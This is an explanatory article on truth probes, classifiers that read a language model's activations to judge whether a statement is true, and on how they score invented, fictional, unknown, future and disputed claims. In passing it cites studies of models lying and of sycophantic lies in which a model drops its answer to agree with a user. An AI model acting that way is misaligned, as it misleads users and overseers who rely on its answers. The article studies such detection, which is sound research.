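# How truth probes score claims that are unverifiable, disputed or unknown to the language model

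## What a truth probe is and which claims it is not trained on

A truth probe is a small classifier that scores whether a statement is true, using numbers computed inside a language model as it processes the statement. Researchers build these probes because a model can produce a false sentence even when its internal state distinguishes that sentence from a true one. They hope to use probes where people have no other check. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the main difficulty as finding patterns that carry over to questions whose answers human evaluators cannot verify. Yet researchers train nearly all truth probes on short statements that anyone can verify, such as statements about the locations of cities.

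### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits the statement "The city of Riga is in Latvia." into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with the full stop as a token of its own. Each token starts as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes every token's vector using that token and the ones before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model common in this research, has 32 layers, and each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers. Experimenters usually take the activation at the final full stop because that token comes last, so its activation can draw on the whole sentence.

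A linear probe reduces those 4,096 numbers to one. In the version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use, the calculation starts from the activation *h* and subtracts μ, the average activation over the training statements. It then multiplies each remaining number by a weight and adds up the products:

*s* = *w* · (*h* − μ)

The list of weights *w* is the truth direction, and *s* is the probe score. A positive score puts the statement on the true side of the boundary and a negative score puts it on the false side. Scores further from zero mean the statement is further from the boundary. The logistic function, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. To use invented scores, if the Riga statement scored 3.2, *p* would be 0.96, and if "The city of Riga is in Portugal" scored −2.5, *p* would be 0.08. The probe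 has no output for "no answer", so it gives a score even to a sentence about a city that does not exist.

Choosing *w* requires labeled activations. Logistic regression searches for the weights that give the correct labels the highest probability. The mean-difference probe computes *w* without a search, by subtracting the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023) introduced this method as "mass-mean probing" in *The Geometry of Truth*. They worried that the direction found by logistic regression could tilt away from the real truth direction when another feature of the sentences partly overlaps with it.

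On larger models, mean-difference and logistic regression probes classify about equally well, but the directions they find affect the model differently. Marks and Tegmark added each direction to the activations of false statements in LLaMA-2-13B and measured how far the model's own true-or-false answers moved. With probes trained on city statements, the mean-difference direction closed 77% of the gap between false and true statements, while the logistic regression direction closed 13%.

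### Ranking and calibration

A common measure of a truth probe's quality is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 2.1, 0.8 and −0.3, and two false ones score 0.2 and −1.5. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the statements well but gives the false ones higher scores.

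A probe is calibrated if its converted values match how often claims are true, so about 70% of the claims it gives 0.7 are true. A probe can rank claims perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If it gave 0.60 to every true claim and 0.55 to every false one, its AUROC would be 1, but none of the claims at 0.55 would be true.

AUROC also allows a simple check on whether a probe's performance comes from the model or from the probe itself. Bao and colleagues trained four types of probe on statements about animals, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B, and every one reached an AUROC of 1.0. When they replaced the model's weights with random numbers and repeated the procedure, the AUROCs fell to between 0.50 and 0.58. So the probes were detecting something the model had learned in training.

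Both measures can be calculated only on claims labeled true or false, so even a perfect AUROC does not show how the probe scores claims without these labels.

### High accuracy on settled facts

Two 2023 papers set the pattern for the training data. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 sentences on six topics, mostly by filling in templates from reference tables. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and replacing the 1 with a value from another row of the table gives the false version. They trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, reaching average accuracies of 71% with OPT-6.7b and 83% with LLaMA2-7b. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it has no single truth direction.

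Marks and Tegmark used linear probes and even simpler statements. Probes trained only on number comparisons ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy on the larger models.

Later work has questioned how well these probes generalize, and negation was an early problem. Marks and Tegmark report that Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on sentences containing "not". Bao and colleagues attributed such failures to the models. Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on the negated versions in all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded in all six with the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success, which is a low bar. The choice of layer matters too. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative city statements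 and got nearly perfect results from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 the same probes had an AUROC near 0 on the negated statements. A probe would behave this way if it responded to whether a city and a country match, regardless of what the sentence asserts about them.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on any one of five types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four. But the probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lies, where the model drops its original answer to agree with a user.

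All of these tests, including the unfavourable ones, use strictly selected items with an answer key. Azaria and Mitchell required every statement to have a clear label and to rest on information in the model's training data, and they removed 48 scientific facts that at least one of two annotators had questioned. Marks and Tegmark limited their cities to those with more than 500,000 people in widely recognised countries. They also adapted CommonClaim, a collection of statements that people had labelled true, false or neither, and removed every statement that was labelled "neither" or on which the labellers disagreed.

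Experimenters who want to know whether a model represents truth at all leave out facts the model never learned, because these would make the result harder to interpret. As a result, truth coincides with several other properties in the training data. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" is true, but it is also widely believed, easy to verify and familiar to the model, and a probe could be detecting any of these properties. Marks and Tegmark did rule out one alternative, that probes detect how probable the text is. Among their negated city statements, true sentences tend to be less probable than false ones (a correlation of −0.63), yet truth probes still transferred to negated statements. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable" with their data.

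Azaria and Mitchell's classifier called too many sentences true when they tested it on sentences that didn't come from their templates. They had OPT-6.7b generate 245 sentences. Three human judges labelled 48.6% of them true, while the classifier labelled about 70% true. With activations from the 28th layer, its AUROC was 0.76 but its accuracy was only 64%, because the cut-off of 0.5 was far too low. Raising the cut-off to about 0.88, a value they chose using 30% of the sentences, increased accuracy on the rest to 71%. They suspected that the classifier labelled any sentence that seemed plausible as true.

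### Five kinds of undetermined claim

A claim is undetermined here if its truth is not yet fixed or does not exist, if the model does not know it, or if people do not agree on it. Grouping these claims together causes confusion because it combines two separate questions. The first is whether a fact makes the claim true or false. The second is whether the model has grounds for an answer, either stored from its training data or reachable by computation.

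| Kind of claim | Example | Is there a fact that settles it? | Does the model have grounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entity | "The city of Ombrelitz is in Latvia." | No such city exists | None about the city |
| Fictional entity | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor." | In the story, yes | Plenty, about the story |
| Real fact that the model never learned or cannot compute | "Tiztoutine has more than 5,000 inhabitants." | Yes | None, or no finished calculation |
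| Future event | "It will snow in Riga on 1 January 2030." | Not yet | Partial, from past winters |
| Disputed claim | "Eating meat is wrong." | People disagree about that too | Arguments on several sides |

Claims about invented entities come closest to clearly having no answer, but how to label them is still a choice. One can label the sentence about Ombrelitz false, because Latvia has no such city, or neither true nor false, because the name refers to nothing.

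Whether a claim about a fictional entity has a settled truth value depends almost entirely on the labeling convention. Ying and colleagues label the Frodo sentence true because it is true in Tolkien's story, and under that convention it is as settled as the location of Riga. Azaria and Mitchell tested claims about the real world that mention a fictional character. Their classifier gave "Harry Potter is fictional" a score of 0.93 and "Harry Potter is real" a score of 0.002. A fictional claim is undetermined only when the sentence is set inside the story but the dataset's labels are about the real world.

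Azaria and Mitchell use Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco, to show how a model can generate the words "Tiztoutine has a population of" and then have no figure in its training data to finish the sentence. Somebody could count the inhabitants, so a claim about the population can be verified even when it is unknown to the model.

Claims that a model cannot compute belong in the same row of the table, though here the model lacks a finished calculation rather than a fact. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece ..." This requires no more geography than the simple city statements, but the model also has to count, and to finish counting by the time it reaches the full stop. Truth directions were reliable mainly for plain recall, and broke down where the verdict depended on computing and storing intermediate results. A missing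 fact and an unfinished calculation may therefore produce quite different activations, even though the model cannot answer in either case.

The snow claim is about the future, so nothing has yet happened to make it true or false. But a model trained on ample text about Latvian winters has decent grounds for a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. It might well have better grounds for that credence than for one about Tiztoutine's population, even though the population can already be counted.

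Disputed claims are the most varied group. Some are about matters of fact on which experts disagree, such as the effect of a minimum wage on employment. With moral claims, people also dispute whether there is any fact to find. Ying and colleagues include thousands of moral statements in their training data, but these describe conduct that people generally recognise as right or wrong, such as telling a jury the correct information, so contested moral claims are left out.

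### How dates change a claim's status

Whether a claim is undetermined also depends on when one asks, and the answer can change quickly. In May 2026, *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026) still described the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as a million-dollar problem that hardly anyone was attempting. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct.

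Consider what this did to three sentences:

- "The Riemann hypothesis is true" did not change its truth value in November. Mathematics had fixed the answer all along, and what people gained was the grounds.
- "Someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis before 2027" was a claim about a future event in May. It is now a settled truth.
- "Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis" was true in May and is false now.

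A language model's training data contains little or nothing from after its knowledge cutoff. For a model with a cutoff in mid-2026, the Riemann hypothesis is still an open conjecture. If a probe on that model gives "The Riemann hypothesis is true" a high score, the score cannot come from Alpöge's proof and more likely comes from the favourable opinion that many mathematicians already held. The training data also strongly supports the sentence "Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis", but that evidence is out of date. A high score for this sentence would reflect stale knowledge, so an experimenter would be wrong to classify it as "unknown to the model".

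A test set of undetermined claims needs to record when someone last checked the labels and the knowledge cutoff of the model under test. Old lists of open problems are an especially poor source. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute says it had already responded on 10 September to claims of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the same list of million-dollar prize problems as the Riemann hypothesis.

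## How a two-way probe scores a claim without a settled answer

A two-way probe has to score even a claim about an invented city, such as "The city of Ombrelitz is in Latvia". Because of how the score is calculated, such a claim can score low even when the model has no evidence against it. The calculation also makes a score near 0.5 harder to interpret than it seems.

### What the probe leaves out

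The probe score has a shorter form, in which a single offset *b* replaces the subtraction of the average activation:

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

The offset fixes where the boundary lies, and the logistic function converts *s* to *p* as before.

Any activation *h* is the sum of a part along *w* and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles adds zero to *w* · *h*, however large it is. Each activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 4,096 numbers, so it can change in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score.

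Suppose an activation had only two entries, the second of which measured how familiar the names in the sentence are. Let *w* be (2, 0) and *b* be 0. A sentence about Riga with the activation (1.6, 5) and a sentence about Ombrelitz with the activation (1.6, −5) both score 3.2, which converts to 0.96. The probe's output does not reflect the difference between the known name and the unknown one, which is clear in the model's activations. Training would not correct this, because when every training sentence is about a well-known city, familiarity does not help separate the true sentences from the false ones.

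In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) make the same criticism of two-way probes in general: they have no category for contested claims or claims about entities missing from the training data, so they classify these claims as true or false.

### How an invented claim gets 0.12

Suppose a probe gives true claims an average score of +4, false claims −4 and invented claims −2. These scores convert to 0.98, 0.02 and 0.12. Someone who read 0.12 as a probability would conclude that the model rates the invented claims as very likely false.

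The same scores could arise without any evidence against the invented claims. Suppose the truth direction measures how strongly the model links the city to the country. The strength is 8 for true claims, 0 for false ones, and 2 for invented ones, because some of the invented names resemble real Latvian ones. Training puts the boundary halfway between the true and false claims, at 4, and the score is the strength minus 4. The invented claims therefore score −2, on the false side, even though they have slightly more evidence for them than the false claims do. A score of zero marks the midpoint between the two groups of training sentences, so claims with no evidence either way can fall anywhere on the scale.

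If the score of 0.12 were a credence, the probe would have to give "The city of Ombrelitz is not in Latvia" a score of 0.88. But a probe that responds to the strength of the link may well give the negated sentence 0.12 too. The two scores would then add up to 0.24 rather than 1, so they could not both be credences.

### The scale and the offset

Whether a value looks intermediate also depends on the length of *w*. Multiplying *w* and *b* by the same positive number leaves every claim on the same side of the boundary and in the same order, so accuracy and AUROC do not change. The converted values do:

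| Scale of *w* and *b* | True claims | Invented claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 0.9997 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| Original | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Halved | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Halved again | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The second halving lowers 0.88 to 0.73 for the true claims without changing the model or the ranking. An experimenter using the bottom row might report that the probe's scores for invented claims are inconclusive, while one using the top row might report that the probe classifies them as false with high confidence.

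The scale of a probe's scores depends on the type of probe. The simplest mean-difference probe of Marks and Tegmark doesn't rescale *w* after the subtraction, so the average true score exceeds the average false score by the squared length of *w*. If a model's activations were all twice as large, every score would be four times as large. A support vector machine, which places the boundary where the gap between the groups is widest, gives only distances from that boundary. Bao and colleagues therefore added Platt scaling, which converts the distances to probabilities by fitting a multiplier and an offset to the training labels after the direction is fixed. This can calibrate the probe on settled claims, but the fit doesn't include any invented claims.

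The offset can shift too. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies a truth probe trained on plain text to statements in a chat format. The direction still worked but the offset was different, so the study compares gaps between groups of statements and does not interpret absolute values. In the worked example, a shift of +2 would move the invented claims from 0.12 to 0.5.

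### What a value of 0.5 can hide

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a score of 0.5 may mean either that the model is uncertain about the claim or that the probe cannot separate true from false claims in that region of activation space. The logistic function forces the score between 0 and 1 but does not calibrate it, so the score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Average scores can also mislead. Suppose a probe scores 50 invented claims at 0.95 and another 50 at 0.05, perhaps because the names in one group sound Latvian. The average is 0.5, although the probe classified every claim with high confidence. A hundred claims that each scored 0.5 would have the same average. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the experimenter publishes the distribution of scores, or at least the share that fall between, say, 0.4 and 0.6.

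### How training discourages middle values

Logistic regression learns from labels of 0 and 1. Its loss for a true claim is −ln *p*, which is 0.69 at *p* = 0.5, 0.11 at 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99. Once every training claim is on the correct side of the boundary, lengthening *w* reduces the total loss, so the weights would grow forever. Practitioners prevent this by adding a penalty on large weights, and the strength they choose for it determines how extreme the probe's values are.

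This penalty can favor middle values. If 70% of the training claims with a certain score were true, the best value for them would be 0.7, with an average penalty of 0.61, compared with 0.76 for a value of 0.9. But a training set of easy, settled facts contains few such mixtures, so the probe is rarely trained to produce a value like 0.7.

Contrast-consistent search penalises middle values directly. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, designed this method to train a probe without labels. They answer each question both ways ("Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No") and take an activation for each version. They subtract the average "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from their own groups, so that the answer word gives less of a clue. The probe then outputs *p*₊ for the "Yes" version and *p*₋ for the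 "No" version, and training minimises this loss:

(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two values add up to 1. The right-hand term is small when at least one value is close to 0.

| *p*₊ | *p*₋ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The pair (0.5, 0.5) has 25 times the loss of (0.9, 0.1). Even if the model's credence were exactly 0.7, the probe would reduce its loss by moving towards (1, 0). In logistic regression, by contrast, an output of 0.7 can minimise the loss.

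Burns and colleagues added the confidence term because without it, a probe could answer 0.5 to everything and reach a loss of zero, which they call a "degenerate solution". They also interpret the term as the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. That made sense for their questions, which all had well-defined answers, but the principle is in doubt for undetermined claims. Burns and colleagues left calibration and less clear-cut cases to future work.

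The loss also favours "false". If a probe gives every statement the same value *k*, the loss is (2*k* − 1)² + *k*², which reaches its minimum of 0.2 at *k* = 0.4. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, used this minimum as a baseline and found that trained probes sometimes had a higher loss on new questions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, removed the bias by replacing the confidence term with the square of the smallest of *p*₊, *p*₋, 1 − *p*₊ and 1 − *p*₋. Constant answers of 0.4 and 0.6 then give the same loss, and a constant answer of 0.5 gives a higher one.

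Some of the 0.5s this method does produce come from contradictions. The final value for a question is the average of *p*₊ and 1 − *p*₋. Roger found a bump around 0.5 on new questions and traced it to probes that scored "Yes" and "No" as both true or both false. If both get 0.95, the final value is the average of 0.95 and 0.05, which is 0.5. The loss for that question is 1.71, nearly seven times the loss at (0.5, 0.5), but the final value looks like ordinary uncertainty.

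A probe can be confident and consistent without identifying truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, if *p*₊ is 1 and *p*₋ is 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse holds for the rest, both terms of the loss are zero. They then tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, by ending each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. The probe's accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance, and in many training runs it perfectly separated the prompts by their final word.

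### Five accounts of what the score tracks

Training a probe on labeled statements about cities keeps it from learning to detect something unrelated, such as mentions of bananas. But the labels still leave at least five properties the probe could learn to detect, all of which give the same result for "The city of Riga is in Latvia".

If the score measures truth in the world, it can do so only for facts that training conveyed to the model, because an activation depends only on the text and the model's weights. If a new census changed the population figure for Tiztoutine tomorrow, the model's activations would stay the same. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that models encode as consistency with the majority of training examples, which would mean that a popular error scores as true.

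On one reading, the score reflects the model's credence, meaning how likely the claim is given everything the model has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define their three labels in these terms. A claim is true for a model if its probability reaches a threshold, false if the probability of its negation reaches a threshold, and neither if both fall short. By this definition, the claim that the invented city of Ombrelitz is in Latvia would count as false rather than neither, because few of the world's cities are in Latvia and a sensible credence would be very low. *Not One Belief* (2026) also cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction of a probe for accuracy is nearly at right angles to the direction behind the confidence a model expresses in words. This is evidence against the credence reading only if the expressed confidence is a good guide to credence.

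The score may reflect how plausible a claim looks. Marks and Tegmark tested a narrow version of this idea by training probes on 10,000 non-factual texts that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on Spanish translations, where truth and text probability correlate at 0.95, but worse than chance on some datasets where the more probable sentences tend to be false. Yet when the researchers added the mean-difference direction from the non-factual texts to LLaMA-2-13B's activations on false statements, it closed 70% of the gap between the model's answers on false and true statements. The direction from city statements closed 77%. They could not explain why a direction that classifies so poorly had such a large effect.

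The score may track successful recall, being high when the model retrieves a stored fact that matches the sentence and low otherwise. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model might represent "accurate factual recall" and "close association" on the way to a more general notion of truth. The link between city and country in the worked example is such a feature.

**Endorsement.** A language model can continue text by many speakers, so the score may show what the current speaker would assert. Farquhar and colleagues added a character called Alice and chose her opinion of each film review at random. Probes trained without labels predicted Alice's opinion and no longer predicted whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may simply have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the answer.

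Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, avoid that objection. They trained probes on labelled statements about uncontroversial facts and varied only the persona they told Llama 3.1 8B to adopt. For disputed claims that they expected liberals to endorse, the linear probe's median value was 86% with no instruction, 98% with a liberal Democrat persona and well below 50% with a conservative Republican one. Accuracy on ordinary facts stayed high throughout, so a test on those facts alone would have missed the effect. Earlier text can also change the score without any persona. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed supporting and contradicting sentences before a claim and found that truth directions are sensitive to this context.

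The accounts differ on undetermined claims. The table assumes a probe calibrated on settled facts and uses the earlier examples: Ombrelitz, Frodo, the population of Tiztoutine, snow in Riga and the ethics of eating meat.

| Account | Invented entity | Fictional entity | Real fact unknown to the model | Future event | Disputed claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth in the world | Low, if "no such city" makes the claim false | Low, unless the story sets the standard | Matches the actual population | No prediction before the date | Matches the fact, if there is one |
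| Credence | Low for any one country, high for the negation | High about the story, low about the real world | Near the share of similar towns that are that large | Near the past frequency of snow | Middling where the evidence is balanced |
| Plausibility | Higher if the name sounds Latvian | High for familiar wording | High for an ordinary-sounding size | High for January, low for July | Possibly high for both sides |
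| Successful recall | Low for the claim and its negation | High | Low for the claim and its negation | Low for the claim and its negation | Low, unless one side's view is stored as fact |
| Endorsement | High if the speaker treats the city as real | High for a narrator, low for a historian | Follows the speaker's assertion | High for a speaker who forecasts snow | Changes with the persona |

A low score for Ombrelitz fits several rows, so an experimenter can learn very little from it. Comparing the scores of related sentences is more informative. Adding "not" separates credence from recall, because the two scores should add up to 1 if the probe measures credence, and both should be low if it measures recall. Replacing "Ombrelitz" with a name that sounds Portuguese tests whether the probe measures plausibility. Changing the speaker while keeping the claim fixed tests whether it measures endorsement,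 though a defender of the credence account could reply that the instruction has changed which character's credence the probe picks up.

The score may also combine several of these properties, since *w* can be a sum of several directions. Roger trained a series of 20 probes with contrast-consistent search, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, and their accuracy declined only slightly. When Roger instead removed the mean-difference direction from the activations, the accuracy of both contrast-consistent search and probes trained with labels fell to chance. One explanation is that the mean-difference direction combines everything that differs on average between true and false sentences. On settled facts, these properties all move the score the same way. If an invented name removes some of them, the score depends on those that remain.

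### A sentence that no two-way probe can classify

For one kind of claim, the correct answer depends on the probe's own output. Jansma, in *Truth is not a direction*, considers the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." The sentence is true if the probe classifies it as false, and false if the probe classifies it as true. The probe is wrong either way, and more training data or a non-linear classifier would not help. Jansma concludes that no probe can capture truth exactly for a language rich enough to describe that probe and its outputs. The argument adapts Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain its own complete definition of truth.

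The problem is more limited than the comparison with Tarski may suggest. The sentence has a definite truth value, which anyone can find by running the probe. A different probe could classify it correctly, because the sentence is about only one probe's output. As with the claim about Tiztoutine, a fact settles it, but the model has no obvious access to that fact.

Jansma also tried the attack on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 120 sentences and 94% accurate on 36 others. The probe gave scattered scores to sentences of this kind but scored "This sentence is written in English" accurately. The scatter shows how this probe behaves on odd input, but the argument would also hold if the scores had all been the same.

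A three-way probe, which can also answer "neither", must still mislabel some sentences. One example is "The probe classifies this sentence as false." If the probe answers "neither", it has not classified the sentence as false, so the sentence is false and "neither" is the wrong label. "True" is wrong for the same reason, and "false" is wrong because that answer makes the sentence true.

This problem is closely related to the liar paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (Beall, Glanzberg and colleagues, 2026) uses the name FLiar for the sentence "FLiar is false". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* explains why calling such a sentence neither true nor false does not work. The sentence would then not be false, but it asserts that it is false, so it would be false after all. A philosopher can reply that "is false" sometimes has no definite application,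 but that reply is not available here because the probe's output is a recorded fact.

Allowing degrees of truth helps slightly. Jansma notes that "This sentence is not true" is consistent at exactly 0.5, the only value *x* for which *x* = 1 − *x*. But no score is consistent for "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". Any score below 0.5 makes the sentence true, so it should have scored 1, and any score of 0.5 or more makes it false, so it should have scored 0. In any case, an ordinary logistic probe does not compute its scores by solving for consistent values.

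The third class does help if "neither" means only that the probe assigns no verdict. The probe then fails to identify the sentence as false, but does not mislabel it.

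## Invented and fictional entities as test cases

A probe with a "neither" label usually learns that label from statements about invented places, drugs and words. No fact makes these statements true or false, but they also contain names that were absent from the model's training data. The probe could be detecting either property, and a high "neither" score for "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" would not show which.

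Fictional entities help to separate whether something exists from whether it is familiar to the model. Bikini Bottom, the undersea town where the cartoon character SpongeBob lives, does not exist, but a model has probably read a lot about it.

| | Familiar name | Unfamiliar name |
|---|---|---|
| A real-world fact settles the claim | Surat is in India | An obscure real town is in China |
| No real-world fact settles the claim | Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean | Norminsk is in Jamoates |

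A direction that represents missing truth value should respond to both claims in the bottom row, while one that represents strange names should respond to both claims in the right-hand column, including the one about the real town.

### The statements

The largest study of this contrast is *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* by Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025). They first posted it in November 2025 as *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, with 16 models. The current version has 21 models and adds a group of statements, and some of its results are very different.

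The study covers city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. The true, false and original synthetic statements come from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, two of its co-authors, who made the synthetic names with a random name generator. Dies and colleagues added fictional statements that use the same templates, such as "Snozzberry is a type of berry". The fictional cities come from books, films, comics and games, and the invented words come from Roald Dahl's vocabulary and from Dothraki and Na'vi, two languages created for the screen. Dies and colleagues classify all the fictional statements as neither true nor false, including those that are correct within their story.

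They also added a second synthetic group to control for a confound in spelling and wording. The original synthetic statements have nearly the same distribution of bigrams (pairs of neighbouring text units) as the true and false statements, while the fictional ones have a different distribution. The new synthetic names imitate the fictional distribution. If spelling explained the results, the two synthetic groups should behave differently.

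### Relabelling a group as true

Dies and colleagues first train a baseline linear probe, sAwMIL, to separate true statements from all others. The probe learns from all of a statement's tokens rather than only the last. They then take one group of statements labeled neither true nor false, change its label to "true", retrain the probe, and compare the original and retrained probes on the same held-out true statements.

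A retraction is a true statement that the baseline probe accepted and the retrained probe rejects. An expansion is a true statement that moves the other way. Each rate has its own denominator:

retraction rate = retractions / true statements accepted at baseline

expansion rate = expansions / true statements rejected at baseline

Suppose the baseline probe accepts 90 of 100 true statements. The retrained probe rejects 7 of those 90 and accepts 5 of the other 10. The retraction rate is 7/90, or 7.8%, and the expansion rate is 5/10, or 50%. The number of accepted statements falls only from 90 to 88.

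As a control, Dies and colleagues also relabel random vectors that have the same average and spread as the model's real activations but correspond to no sentence.

### What the retrained probes did

The percentages below pool the published counts for all 21 models. "Lost" is the retraction rate and "gained" is the expansion rate.

| Group relabelled as true | Cities: lost | Cities: gained | Medicine: lost | Medicine: gained | Words: lost | Words: gained |
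|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, bigrams like real statements | 0.8% | 63% | 3.0% | 52% | 5.1% | 60% |
| Synthetic, bigrams like fiction | 0.9% | 44% | 3.1% | 23% | 5.7% | 32% |
| All fictional | 2.2% | 40% | 1.9% | 37% | 5.1% | 45% |
| Fictional, true in the story | 1.8% | 32% | 2.0% | 19% | 4.9% | 33% |
| Noise | 1.9% | 14% | 3.1% | 14% | 4.8% | 21% |

Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar synthetic statements generally cause more instability than familiar fictional ones, particularly when the models are prompted. The probe retractions barely support this conclusion. Synthetic statements cause more retractions than fictional ones in the medical data but fewer in the city data, and the two groups barely differ in the word data. In the medical data, random vectors cause as many retractions as synthetic statements do, so the meaning of those statements may have contributed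 nothing.

The differences are larger for expansions. Relabelling the original synthetic group causes the most expansions in every domain, while relabelling noise causes the fewest. Spelling may matter, because relabelling the synthetic statements with fiction-like bigrams causes far fewer expansions than relabelling the original ones. Group size cannot explain the gap in medicine, where each synthetic group has 1,000 statements.

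The earlier sixteen-model version showed a much stronger effect on retractions. For word definitions, relabelling the synthetic statements made the probe reject 47% of the true statements it had accepted, compared with 6% for fictional statements and 4% for noise. The study reported 32.7% for synthetic statements because it divided by all true statements, including those the baseline probe had rejected. In the current version, the rate is between 5% and 6%.

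The result fell from 47% to about 5% after the experiment was redesigned, possibly because the new design has an extra synthetic group. When the current experiment relabels one synthetic group as true, the other keeps the label "not true". If the two groups have similar activations, the conflicting labels may largely cancel out and leave the probe's boundary almost unchanged. The models and datasets also changed, so we can't determine the cause from the published totals. Whatever the cause, a result that drops this much after a redesign is weak evidence about how language models represent truth.

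### Is familiarity the cause?

Nobody outside the companies that train these models can check exactly what the models have read, so Dies and colleagues estimate familiarity from the probability that the model gives to the tokens of each statement's object, such as the country or disease. For the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, the averages are:

| Domain | True | False | Fictional | Synthetic (original) |
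|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.236 | 0.229 | 0.167 | 0.022 |
| Medicine | 0.378 | 0.363 | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Words | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.033 | 0.003 |

By this measure, fictional cities are nearly eight times as familiar as synthetic ones, while fictional medicine is less than twice as familiar as synthetic medicine. Yet relabelling fictional statements causes more retractions than relabelling synthetic ones in cities, and fewer in medicine. If familiarity prevented retractions, fictional statements should have a bigger advantage over synthetic ones in cities than in medicine. Words have the widest familiarity gap, at about eleven times, but fictional and synthetic statements about them have similar retraction rates.

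The familiarity measure is also crude. True and false statements get nearly the same value, although "India" ought to be much more likely than a randomly chosen country after "The city of Surat is located in". Much of the average may come from the later tokens of long names, such as "Republic" after "Dominican", in which case the measure partly reflects how predictable a name's spelling is rather than what the model knows about the place.

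### Distances between the groups

In the sixteen-model version, Dies and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far apart the groups' activations were. This distance is roughly how far, on average, points in one group must move to match the distribution of another.

In 14 of the 16 models, synthetic statements were close to true and false ones, while fictional statements formed a separate, distant group. In the other two, the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-9B, all four kinds of statement were close together. These distances did not follow the bigram statistics. Fictional word definitions had the most unusual bigrams but were closer to the factual statements than the other fictional groups were.

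In most of these models, claims about Bikini Bottom and claims about Norminsk are not close together, so these models do not place every claim without a truth value in one region. The two groups could still share a "neither" direction, one that separates both of them from true and false statements. Wasserstein distance reflects every difference between the activations, including differences in subject matter, so two groups can be far apart overall and still have the same value along one direction.

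One could test what a "neither" direction detects by training it on synthetic statements and applying it, unchanged, to fictional ones. High "neither" scores for statements about Bikini Bottom would suggest that it detects missing truth value, and low scores would suggest that it detects strange names. The relabelling experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because it trains a new probe for each condition.

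### Retractions and beliefs

Dies and colleagues describe a statement as one of the model's beliefs if a probe classifies it as true, and they describe a retraction as the withdrawal of a belief. In the probe experiments, however, the model's weights, input sentences and activations stay the same. The experimenters change only the labels, which changes the boundary that the probe learns.

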